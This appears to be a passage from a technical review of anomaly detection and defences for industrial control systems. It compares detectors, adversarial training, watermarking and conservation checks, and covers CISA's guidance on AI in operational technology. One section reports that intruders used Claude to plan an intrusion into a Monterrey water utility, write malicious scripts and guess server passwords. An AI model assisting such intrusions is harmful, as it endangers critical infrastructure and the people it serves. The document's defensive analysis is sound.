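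The table makes the classical family look somewhat better than any single detector. Each figure is for the family's best detector on that disturbance, chosen from four classical detectors or two neural ones. An operator would have to run all four classical detectors to match the whole classical column, and together they could raise up to 12 false alarms a day at a budget of 0.1% each.

Operators might still notice the disturbance despite these low figures. An hour contains 120 readings at this sampling rate, so a detector that flags 12% of them would raise about 14 alarms in that hour, compared with 3 false alarms in a normal day.

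### Why one simple detector is not enough

The classical detectors fail in different cases. Change-point detection measures how fast the channels change. Adding a constant offset to a channel leaves the differences between successive readings the same, and on the plant this detector did no better than chance against such offsets at any severity. When sensors were stuck at a fixed value, it did worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.44, because a stuck sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's.

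PCA detected the stuck sensors perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000, because they were stuck at unusual values. The autoencoder also did well, at 0.965. But at the second severity level, with false alarms limited to 0.1%, no neural detector flagged more than 10% of these readings. The area under the curve averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept.

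Blakely also tested whether the simulator at least predicts which detectors will do best. At the 0.1% budget, the agreement between the detector rankings on the two processes was 0.54, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. About 22% of detector pairs swapped order. The agreement was positive in every version of the analysis but often not statistically significant, so a simulator is at best a rough guide to which detectors an operator should try first.

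Rankings varied more between disturbances than between processes. The median agreement between rankings for two different disturbances was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, compared with 0.60 between the plant and the simulator for the same disturbance. The choice of disturbances may therefore matter as much for a test as the choice of plant.

### Limits of the comparison

The 1.00 scores are evidence about detecting unusual readings in general, not about evasion, because the disturbances were not designed to fool any particular detector. An attacker who could query the detector or knew its threshold might do much better.

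Blakely also added the disturbances to finished recordings, so the controllers couldn't respond to them. In a running plant, a controller's response could reveal a disturbance or partly compensate for it.

The test data came from the same period as the training data, and the thresholds were also set on training data, so the study can't show how well the detectors would work after later drift. This overlap may well have helped the neural detectors, because a flexible network can fit the normal readings of that period very closely. If so, it doesn't explain why they did badly on the plant.

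The settings might explain part of this result. Blakely used the same ones on both processes and never tuned the neural detectors. The autoencoder compressed its input to four numbers for both, although the plant has almost three times as many channels as the other process. PCA automatically kept enough components to explain 95% of the variation. A larger autoencoder might have done better on the plant, but an operator would then have to tune the detector at every site.

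The simulator models a chemical process, while the real plant is a sodium loop with different sensors and controls. Blakely therefore doesn't claim that simulation itself caused the difference in results.

Both processes ran almost entirely at a steady state. Of the 2,796 segments in the plant's record, 96.4% were steady and none came from start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in plants that change often, because a simple model of one steady state would no longer describe normal operation. Blakely has only just submitted the paper for publication.

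### Results from distillation plants

Other researchers have found a similar gap with ordinary faults. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods, 26 of them deep neural networks, on the simulator and on two pilot plants that ran continuously. It extends *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data* (Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues, 2024). According to Blakely's summary, average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the score used and the process.

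The distillation study covers more methods and more real plants than Blakely's, but it uses each process's own faults and doesn't fix a false-alarm rate in advance. Blakely's study applies the same disturbances to both processes at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their conclusions are similar despite the different equipment, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to the sodium loop.

Results from a third real plant are similar, but less detailed. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) describes 119 experiments on a small glass distillation column, many with deliberately caused faults. In preliminary tests on this column's data, methods that had given excellent results on Tennessee Eastman data gave "only very poor results", but the paper reports no scores for these tests. Batch data is also hard for detectors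 because a batch process never settles into a steady state.

Arweiler and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator, which adds some noise to the output of a physical model but still produces essentially deterministic data. A real plant has more varied imperfections. In their own column, the manufacturer's stated uncertainty is 0.06% for two of the flow meters and 15% for another.

Werner and colleagues tried to simulate the same experiments. They adjusted their model to one experiment and used it to predict the others, and the predictions were generally good. But the resulting dataset contains simulated versions of only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. The model can't represent foaming, for example, or sensor data corrupted by noise or drift. Testing a detector only on these simulations would leave out some of the problems that occur in the real column.

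This work could help settle the question that Blakely's design leaves open, because it provides both real and simulated data for 115 experiments on the same column. If researchers trained the same detectors on both versions, the process would be the same, so any difference in the results would have to come from the simulation. Werner and colleagues have left these tests for later.

### Simple and neural detectors

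Simple methods often do surprisingly well in these comparisons. In Lamberts and colleagues' experiments on SWaT, a detector that only checked whether values stayed within learned limits beat a neural network and came first on one of the time-series scores. Blakely cites work by Kravchik and Shabtai in which PCA detected a large share of the attacks in three industrial datasets when they prepared the data and chose the channels well.

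The evidence doesn't show that neural detectors are worse in general. The LSTM autoencoder in the contamination study scored better than PCA on clean data, and the best networks in Hartung and colleagues' 2023 study clearly beat the untrained network. Networks can also learn nonlinear relations and several operating modes, which a single PCA model can't represent well. In Blakely's tests, neural detectors took about as long as classical ones to score the data, while causal detectors were slower.

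A neural detector needs more justification than a high score on a simulator. An operator could start with two or three simple detectors that measure different things, such as unusual values, combinations of values and rates of change. The neural detector should then have to find disturbances that these miss, on later data from the operator's own plant and with the same total number of false alarms a day.

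## Defences in the model and in the measurements

A detector may keep false alarms within budget on the operator's own plant and still miss an attack designed to evade it. Engineers can defend against such attacks by changing the model, for example by training it on altered data, or by adding evidence from outside the model, such as readings from a second sensor. Every defence depends on assumptions about the attacker and can fail when they are wrong.

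### Training on altered samples

In adversarial training, engineers alter the training data as an attacker would and train the model to give the right answer anyway. The objective is

minimise over θ: average over records of [ max over δ in F(x) of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, J for its loss and y for the correct answer. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change δ to a record x. The outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered record. F(x) is the set of changes the attacker can make. Researchers usually let it include every change up to a norm limit for images, but for a plant it should contain only changes that leave the altered record in the feasible set.

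The choice of F(x) affects which channels the model relies on. Suppose a leak changes one channel by 1 unit and another by 4, and an intruder can change only the second channel, but by any amount. Training against changes of up to 1 unit in every channel teaches the model to rely on the second channel, because such changes can hide the leak completely in the first but still leave 3 units visible in the second. The model then depends on the channel the intruder controls. Training against feasible changes, which affect only the second channel, would teach it to rely on the first.

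Detectors that learn only from normal data have no labelled attacks to alter for adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes a version of this training for forecasting models. It first trains the model on clean data, then computes harmful changes to the inputs and trains the model to predict the true values from the altered inputs. This can make the forecast harder to distort, but a residual detector compares the forecast with the latest reading, which the attacker may also have altered.

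Searching the feasible set can be slow. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* reports that its attacks on tabular models need thousands of model runs for each altered example, which can take seconds. At one second each, a pass over 400,000 records would take more than four days. The paper speeds up training by relaxing some constraints.

It isn't clear how much the feasible set matters in practice. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) found that training on unconstrained examples was enough to protect tabular models against constrained ones. That makes sense if every feasible change is also within the norm limit used in training. In a power grid, however, false data that agree with the grid's equations can exceed any such limit.

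*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested this kind of false data on a simulated 14-bus grid. Training the detector on feasible examples worked better than ordinary adversarial training and raised its recall under attack to 0.53, so it still missed almost half of the attack data.

### Two tests on water-treatment data

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report 95% accuracy on SWaT attack data that they didn't use in training. They altered records from the attack recording to produce 112,480 samples, added 410,400 normal records, trained three classifiers based on decision trees, and tested them on the original attack recording.

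The random forest labelled every record normal and was still 88% accurate. The best classifier, which used gradient boosting, raised no false alarms in 396,019 normal records and detected 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, or 63%. SWaT's longest attack accounts for the same share of the attack readings, so the classifier could have reached this figure by detecting only that attack. The published totals don't show which attacks it detected.

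The test data were also not fully independent of the training data, because the training samples were altered copies of records from the same attacks. The test used ordinary staged attacks, so it didn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the new classifiers.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested their defence on altered data. They left the original detector unchanged and trained separate classifiers to distinguish altered records from original ones. The table shows the accuracy of their random forest on SWaT. Half the records were altered, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

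| Noise used in training | Sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All channels, 1% | All channels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Sensors, 10% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| All channels, 1% | 52% | 56% | 100% | 99% |
| All channels, 10% | 50% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

The columns show the noise used in testing. "All channels" means that the noise also changed valve and pump states. The classifier trained on the smallest changes also detected the larger ones, but the others often did no better than chance on noise that differed from their training data. A neural network generalised less well. On WADI, the random forest was at least 99% accurate for every combination of training and test noise.

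These scores don't cover an adaptive attacker either. Jia and colleagues computed the altered records to fool the original detector and never recomputed them to fool both it and the new classifiers. *ConfGuard*'s engine test did include this step, and training on altered examples lost most of its benefit once the attack was adapted to it. Engineers should therefore repeat the search for attacks after training, against all the models they will deploy.

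### Thresholds that limit the worst undetected error

Adversarial training changes a model's parameters, but engineers can also reduce the harm from an undetected attack by changing only the alarm thresholds. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a set of thresholds and the attacker then chooses the best attack those thresholds allow.

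Each critical sensor s has a model that predicts its reading from other channels, and an alarm goes off if the residual exceeds a threshold τₛ. The attacker knows everything about the detectors and can alter up to B sensors. The aim is to push one critical reading as far from the truth as possible without triggering any alarm. The defender's problem is

minimise over τ: max over s of Dₛ(τ), subject to FA(τ) ≤ FA₀ + γ

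Here Dₛ is the largest undetected error the attacker can cause in sensor s over a given period. FA is the number of false alarms, FA₀ is the number under the original thresholds, and γ is the permitted increase.

The algorithm finds the sensor where an undetected attack would do the most harm and lowers that sensor's detection threshold. It then raises the threshold of the sensor where an attack would do the least harm, to keep the number of false alarms about the same, and repeats both steps. In an example plant with two detectors, each unit of undetected error does 4 units of harm for the level sensor and 1 for the temperature sensor. The residuals follow a standard normal distribution, and the detectors check them 2,880 times a day.

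| Level threshold | Temperature threshold | False alarms a day | Worst level cost | Worst temperature cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.8 | 3.6 | 16 | 11.2 | 3.6 |

The worst cost falls by only 7%. It can't fall much further here because the level detector already uses almost the whole false-alarm budget. The reduction would be larger with more detectors to take false alarms from.

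Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on the five critical sensors of the Tennessee Eastman process. They report that it significantly reduced the attack's impact without increasing the total number of false alarms, but they show the size of the reduction only in charts. Their target of about one false alarm an hour is high, and they optimised the thresholds only for linear regression.

They also found that neural networks predicted the sensors more accurately than linear regression but often allowed larger undetected errors. The attack search was exact for linear regression but approximate for the neural networks, so the networks' worst undetected errors may be even larger than those found. An operator choosing between models should therefore compare the worst undetected error as well as the prediction error.

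### Fixed rules and redundant sensors

A conservation law doesn't depend on training data. The tank balance and the grid's residual check both rule out inconsistent readings, but an attacker who controls enough channels can satisfy both checks. Plants also use rules derived from the control logic. In SWaT, one rule requires a tank's inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the level falling below a limit.

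In Jia and colleagues' experiment, SWaT's rules initially caught 88% of the records altered to fool the neural detector. Of the records caught, 71% broke the same rule, and seven rules never caught anything. With the rules in place, the detector's accuracy was 86%, but it fell to 40% when the attacker could find out whether data passed the rules and kept searching for data that did. The attacker didn't need to see the rules, so operators should restrict access to the results of the rule checks as well as to the rules.

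A redundant sensor can help even when an attacker knows the rules. With three level sensors, software can use the middle reading, so if they show 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6 metres, it uses 2.0. This works if at most one sensor is wrong. More generally, some estimation methods can recover the exact state of a system when fewer than half of its channels are corrupted, provided the others contain enough information.

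Two sensors of the same kind may have the same weakness. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues, in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, give the example of an outside vibration that disturbs a drone's motion sensor and its backup at the same time. Sensors that measure different quantities are harder to compromise together, since they often use different working principles and communication methods. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank and a radar sensor above it are an example.

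Separate sensors also need separate routes to the software. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 1% chance of compromising each of two independent routes. The chance of compromising both is then 0.01%. If both readings instead pass through a single controller that the intruder has a 1% chance of compromising, the second sensor adds no protection against this break-in.

Mertoguno and colleagues describe an external monitor that cannot be accessed from outside. It receives the raw sensor data and compares its own calculations with the main controller's output. This comparison can detect a compromised controller, but not false data that enter at the sensor, because both devices receive the same data. Operators have to buy, calibrate and maintain the extra equipment. Each comparison also needs a tolerance, which ordinary sensor errors will sometimes exceed.

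### Authenticated and time-stamped readings

Authentication checks where a reading came from and whether someone has changed it on the way. The sensor and receiver share a secret key. For each message, the sensor computes a short code from the key, the reading, a timestamp and a counter value. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, the timestamp is too old or the counter value has already appeared.

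A replayed message still has a valid authentication code, and its readings look normal because they were recorded during normal operation. The receiver can instead detect the replay from the message's time and counter. If it accepts delays of up to 2 seconds, it will reject a message recorded an hour earlier. An intruder could still delay messages by up to 2 seconds, which may matter for a relay but probably not for a water tank.

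Authentication works only if the key stays secret. It doesn't help if someone tampers with the sensor itself or alters the signal before the device adds the authentication code. Many older sensors can't compute this code. An operator can install a gateway that computes it for them, but the wire between the sensor and the gateway remains unprotected.

Mertoguno and colleagues warn that encrypting all traffic between a controller's modules can take too much computing time. They add that encryption doesn't help when the controller itself issues false commands, and may hide the intruder's traffic from defenders. Authentication codes leave the readings visible to monitoring software, but they don't stop a compromised controller either. Clock errors and expired keys can also make the receiver reject good readings.

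### Small signals that expose replayed data

Physical watermarking can detect replayed readings even if the sensor can't authenticate them. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the measurements reflect them. Replayed readings fail this check because they reflect earlier changes.

Suppose a controller randomly raises or lowers a pump's speed slightly at each step. Let s(t) be +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and let r(t) be the difference between the measured flow and the flow expected without the change. The software computes

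A = (1/n) × Σ s(t) × r(t+1)

If each change shifts the next flow reading by a, the average A will be close to a when the measurements are genuine and close to zero when they are replayed. With measurement noise of standard deviation σ, the uncertainty in A after n readings is about σ/√n. The table shows how many readings it takes for this uncertainty to fall to one fifth of a, using illustrative numbers with σ = 2 units.

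| Response to each change | Readings needed | Added variation in flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 400 | 0.25 |
| 1 unit | 100 | 1 |

Doubling the watermark's amplitude makes detection four times as fast but quadruples the variance added to the flow. *DynaMark* (2025), which applies watermarking to machine tools, also warns that accurate detection can worsen control performance. It adjusts the watermark during operation, so the signal doesn't always have to be strong.

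*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows that an ordinary residual detector can miss replays in nonlinear plants. It designs the watermark, controller and state estimator together to balance detection against reduced control performance. The evidence comes from simulations.

A watermark works only if the actuator has a measurable effect on the sensor and the intruder can't reproduce that effect. An intruder who can read the current commands and predict the response could add the expected signal to the false data. The defender also needs a good model of the process. According to *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), most methods rely on explicit equations for the process and a small number of measurements. The paper replaces the equations with a learned model for controllers that use cameras,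 which makes the method more widely usable but gives engineers another model to test.

### How much a conservation law reduces the damage

Conservation checks are useful even when sensors cover only a small part of a network. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, from September 2026, measures this benefit using a digital twin, a model that updates its estimate of a real system with each new measurement. The twin estimates the number of people walking along 9,842 directed street segments in Melbourne, using 58 counters that cover about 1.2% of the segments.

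At each junction, the number of people arriving should equal the number leaving, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations nearby. Any remaining difference is the conservation residual. The twin combines it with the ordinary residual, the difference between predicted and measured counts:

score = (scaled count residual)² + λ × (conservation residual)²

The weight λ sets how strongly an imbalance at the junctions affects the score. With λ = 0, the detector ignores the conservation law. The researchers tested λ = 0 and λ = 10 at nearly the same false-alarm rate, against an attacker with full knowledge of the twin. The table shows the largest share of pedestrian-hours the attacker could place on the wrong streets without raising an alarm.

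| Counters compromised | Without conservation | With conservation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 54% |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | About 51% | 19% |

The law helps most when the attacker controls few devices. An attacker who controls a third of the counters can invent a flow of people that almost balances at every junction. The percentages are estimates, because a better search for attacks could find more damaging false data.

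When five counters sent coordinated false data, the median detection time was 31 hours, compared with 93 hours for the best published detector tested. Even 31 hours would be far too slow for many industrial processes, but the counters report only once an hour.

The benefit depended on using the real street map. With five compromised counters, the detector reduced worst-case damage by 39% using the correct map, but by 9% when the researchers connected locations by distance instead. The distance-based version still caught most simple attacks. The researchers also had to limit how many people could enter or leave buildings in the model, because unlimited movement could account for any imbalance. A water utility would face the same problem if its model allowed unlimited unmetered use.

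The conservation term increased the forecast error by 1.5%. Training took 3.8 hours on a consumer graphics card, and processing each hour of data takes about 21 milliseconds. Measuring the worst-case damage took about 70 hours.

### A guarantee about false alarms

The twin sets its alarm threshold by conformal calibration, a method that can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate. Engineers collect n scores from normal operation, sort them from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position

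k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If the next normal score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, only 10 of its 1,000 possible positions are above the threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 normal scores. With fewer, k is larger than n and the method can't set a threshold.

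The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores under two conditions. First, the old and new scores must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Seasons, wear and new operating modes break this condition. In Melbourne, a threshold set this way for a 1% false-alarm rate produced false alarms in 2.4% of hours. Second, the calibration data must be free of attacks.

To cope with seasonal change, the researchers used the adjusting threshold from their false-alarm tests, which updates the permitted rate after every hour:

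next α = current α + step size × (target − e)

The value of e is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise. This keeps the long-run false-alarm rate close to the target even when normal data change, but it no longer guarantees the rate at any particular moment, as the many false alarms in the pandemic data showed.

Neither version guarantees that the detector will catch an attack. A score made of random numbers could meet the same false-alarm limit.

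### What certified robustness covers

A robustness certificate addresses attacks directly. For a given input, it proves that no change smaller than a radius R can alter the model's output. One common method, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the majority answer has a probability of at least p, the certified L2 radius is

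R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. For a detector that reads 100 time steps from 51 standardised channels, this covers a change of up to 0.23 standard deviations in one reading, or an offset of up to 0.023 standard deviations that lasts for all 100 steps in one channel. A false state for the valve that is open 90% of the time changes one reading by 3.3 standard deviations, which is far more than the radius covers.

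More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides real differences between normal and abnormal data. Running the small autoencoder from Wen and Chen's study on 1,000 noisy copies, one after another, would take about 0.29 seconds, which is far too long for a relay. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates p from a sample.

The usual norms treat a short delay as a large change. The series 0, 0, 5, 5 and 0, 5, 5, 5 have an L2 distance of 5, although the only difference is that the second rises one step earlier. Dynamic time warping stretches series in time to align them before comparing them, so it gives a distance of zero here. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) gives a certificate for anomaly detectors under this measure, which suits data with variable delays better than the usual norms do.

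The pedestrian study found only one such guarantee, and it concerns timing and shape, not physical laws. A large false reading can agree with every other sensor and lie outside the certified radius. The certificate also doesn't show that the original output was correct. If a detector already misses a slow leak, the proof may only show that it will keep missing the leak after small changes to the data.

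### Combining detectors

Detectors that measure different things can catch attacks that the others miss, but only if engineers combine them well. Ghafouri and colleagues averaged the predictions of a linear model and a neural network, and the average was often more vulnerable than the linear model alone. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions. If one model has a residual of +4 and the other −4, the average residual is zero, although each model would raise an alarm by itself at a threshold of 3. With a separate threshold for each model, an attacker has to keep both residuals within their limits.

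*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) combines a varied pool of neural networks with a physical change to the grid. On simulated grids, the pool alone was up to 94.2% accurate at detecting false data designed to fool a neural network. Accuracy rose above 99% when the operator also made moderate changes to the reactance of some lines, which affects how power flows through them. False data that fit the old equations may not fit the new ones. The changes increased generation costs only slightly. But an attacker who learned the new settings could adapt, and a real grid would need equipment that can change reactance.

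Every additional detector can also add false alarms. The next table assumes that three detectors each produce a decision every 30 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that their false alarms are independent.

| When the system raises an alarm | Combined false-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the data | 2.97% | 86 |
| At least two flag the data | 0.03% | 0.9 |
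| All three flag the data | 0.0001% | About one a year |

The stricter rules cause fewer false alarms but can miss an attack that only one detector can see, and catching such attacks is much of the reason for measuring different things. An operator who wants to keep the first rule can set a lower false-alarm limit for each detector. For example, four detectors with a shared limit of 0.1% could each have 0.025%. False alarms often coincide because the same disturbance affects several detectors, so engineers need to measure the combined rate on their own data.

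A robust model can reach the limit on false alarms by itself. In one of the more robust settings tested in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, the detector flagged 9.1% of normal data windows. At one window every 30 seconds, that would be about 262 false alarms a day.

Engineers also have to requalify the system after a change, which means testing again that it is fit for service. The work depends on what they changed:

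| Change | What needs another test |
|---|---|
| Retrained model or new thresholds | False alarms on recent data and a new search for attacks |
| New rule or conservation check | False alarms in every operating mode |
| Additional sensor | Calibration, tolerance and the route to the software |
| Authenticated readings | Delays, clock errors and expired keys |
| Watermark | Detection time, control performance and equipment wear |

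Each time engineers update the model because normal data has drifted, they have to repeat adversarial training and choose the thresholds again, whereas a water balance needs changing only when the pipes or meters change.

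## Physical consequences, safety layers and rules for deployment

Requalification tests measure how often a model is wrong, but the harm from a wrong output depends on the plant around the model: what equipment the output can control, how fast the process responds, who can step in, and which protective equipment still works. These factors also determine how strictly an operator, a regulator or a standards body should treat the model.

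### How much time the process leaves

Suppose the water tank has an area of 10 square metres, overflows at a level of 3 metres and is now filled to 2 metres (all numbers for this tank are illustrative). With an inflow of 36 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 30, the level rises 10 mm a minute, so the tank overflows after 100 minutes. If a wrong command also closes the outlet, the level rises 60 mm a minute and the tank overflows after about 17 minutes. An operator who needs 20 minutes to notice the problem, investigate and act can prevent the first overflow but not the second.

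Most tanks that could do harm have further layers of protection:

| Layer | Acts at | Time left at 10 mm a minute | Time left at 60 mm a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alarm, followed by an operator's response | 2.5 m | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Safety instrumented system, which closes the inlet | 2.8 m | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Overflow pipe | 2.9 m | 10 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

The overflow pipe and a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, need no sensor, power or software, so false data can't disable them. But a mechanical layer protects only against the hazard it was designed for. A pipe that carries 20 cubic metres an hour can't keep up with an inflow of 36, and neither device helps when a pump adds too little chlorine to drinking water. Engineers therefore have to list the remaining layers separately for each hazard.

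They can estimate the combined effect of the layers by multiplying failure rates, a method called layer of protection analysis. Suppose a control error that would overfill the tank happens once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100, and the overflow pipe is blocked one time in 100. The expected number of overflows a year is

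0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million years. If the alarm and the safety instrumented system read the same faulty sensor as the controller, neither works, and only the pipe remains. The result is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one overflow in a thousand years.

This calculation applies to faults that happen by chance. An intruder who can alter the shared sensor may choose a day when one layer is out of service for maintenance, so a steady rate of once in ten years doesn't describe the attack. For attacks, engineers can assume that the model's output is as bad as the equipment allows and check which layers still work. They should look for shared workstations and networks as well as shared sensors. If staff program the controller and the safety instrumented system from the same computer, one break-in can affect both.

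### One error as advice, alarm and command

Suppose a model estimates the tank's level from flow readings, and false readings make the estimate 0.5 metres too low. Filling should stop at 2.5 metres, but the estimate at that level is only 2.0 metres. Each protective layer has its own level sensor.

| Role of the model | Effect of the error | What can still prevent an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model recommends filling beyond 2.5 m | The operator's own check, then every layer in the tank |
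| Alarm | The model raises no alarm at 2.5 m | The ordinary limit alarm and the layers after it |
| Control | The model keeps filling | The ordinary limit alarm, if there is time to respond, and the layers after it |

At a fill rate of 10 mm a minute, the ordinary alarm leaves the operator 50 minutes in all three roles. At 60 mm a minute it leaves 8 minutes, which is too short for the operator in this example. The advisory role is safer at that speed because the operator can compare the advice with another gauge before filling continues.

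If the estimate is instead 0.5 metres too high, a model in control may let the tank run empty, which neither the high-level shutdown nor the overflow pipe can prevent. The plant would need a low-level alarm and perhaps an automatic stop for the pumps that draw from the tank.

Limiting a model to giving advice protects the plant only if someone checks that advice. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators may come to rely on a model, overlook problems it fails to detect, and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check outputs against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and what people can see and hear. Operators have little to check the outputs against if their screens show only the readings that caused the model's error.

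How much evidence an alarm model needs depends on whether the older alarms stay in place. A learned detector that works alongside a fixed limit alarm can fail without removing any protection. If the operator switches off the limit alarm because the detector seems better, the detector becomes a safety layer, and the plant needs much stronger evidence that it works. The agencies expect software safety thresholds to shift from fixed set points towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection may catch more complicated faults, but a fixed limit is easy to keep and test.

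A learned controller leaves the least time for correction. The agencies urge caution because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

### The record of attacks

Some intruders attack a learned model, some attack a plant without any interest in its models, and some use AI as a tool for an ordinary break-in. Evidence about one kind of attack is of little use for estimating how common the others are.

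Attacks on physical infrastructure, such as Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts, are well documented. The evidence for attacks on machine learning models comes overwhelmingly from recorded data, simulators and testbeds. Wang and colleagues described real evasion incidents in cyber-physical systems as still rare, but their survey only runs to March 2023.

Such attacks may also be hard to recognise afterwards. If a detector missed a disturbance, investigators need to know exactly which data it read, but the expert Wilden interviewed said most utilities could not reconstruct this. The agencies advise operators to log each model's inputs and outputs with timestamps and to give each model its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Until more operators do this, the small number of known cases will be weak evidence that attacks on models are rare.

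In the best-documented recent case involving AI and a water utility, the intruders used AI as a tool. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how unknown intruders broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI models.

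The intruders used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and do much of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data they collected. They had shown no earlier interest in OT. After they entered the utility's business network in January, Claude identified a server linking it to industrial systems and assessed the server as an important target. Claude then tried many passwords on the server's login page, but none worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruders had entered the OT network.

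Dragos found that AI had cut work that traditionally takes days or weeks down to hours. The methods were already public, and the models added no new capability against industrial equipment. The company says that it doesn't currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion has exaggerated this danger.

In the Monterrey case, AI helped people without apparent OT knowledge find an industrial target quickly, but they still failed to get in. This supports a weaker claim than that of Rahul Powar, head of the security firm Red Sift, who is quoted in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* as saying that generative AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero".

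Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that operators also need to monitor their OT networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and the Monterrey attempt failed because of a preventive measure, the login. The advice is still sensible, because the same attempt could have succeeded against a default password, and faster intruders leave defenders less time to respond.

The case also matters for learned models, although the intruders didn't attack any. They controlled parts of the business network, where many utilities keep forecasting software and copies of plant data. An intruder there could distort a forecast or contaminate training data without entering the OT network.

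No one can derive a reliable annual rate of attacks on models from this record, but operators can still compare scenarios by asking what an intruder would gain. Someone who can already send commands to a pump has little reason to fool a demand forecast. Fooling a model makes more sense if it hides an attack already under way, or if the intruder can alter the model's inputs but can't control the equipment directly. The second case is a particular concern for models that use outside weather data or run on a supplier's servers.

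### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance with Australia's ASD and agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and consists of four principles:

- understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely;
- consider whether AI suits the particular use in OT;
- set up governance and test the system thoroughly;
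- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, CISA and its partners tell operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet the need without AI. They also want suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, explain how they use a plant's data, and let the operator switch AI features off.

The worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk listed for a wrong prediction is that the operator might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure is usually worse than replacing equipment early, so an operator who copies the example should add a limit on missed failures.

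The agencies recommend testing first on separate equipment, then in realistic setups that include actual hardware, and only then in production. This matches the need to test learned controllers in a closed loop. The agencies also advise operators to keep updating models with new OT data, but this advice conflicts with the evidence on contaminated retraining unless operators review those data.

The agencies are stricter about language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent plausible but false information. A language model can still summarise maintenance records for an engineer, since a mistake in the summary doesn't move any equipment by itself.

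#### Sending data out without letting commands in

The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the OT network. They recommend one-way transfer when data go to a business network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then can't use that link to reach a controller.

This design suits maintenance models. The plant sends vibration and temperature readings out, the model estimates the remaining life, and a crew decides what to do. It can also work for a daily forecast that an operator reviews and enters by hand.

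A controller that needs a new command every second can't wait for someone to type it in, so the model must either send its output back into the OT network or run inside that network. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for safety and because of delays. If a model must send values back, engineers can restrict the return path to a few named set points and have the local controller reject any value outside a fixed range.

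A false sensor reading can still reach the model through a one-way transfer, and a person may act on the result. The copied data also need protection. The agencies point out that network diagrams and control logic remain useful to intruders for years, and that a model trained on short-lived process readings may preserve information about them for longer than the operator intended.

#### Returning to conventional control

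According to the guidance, every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should define in advance the performance and safety thresholds at which this happens.

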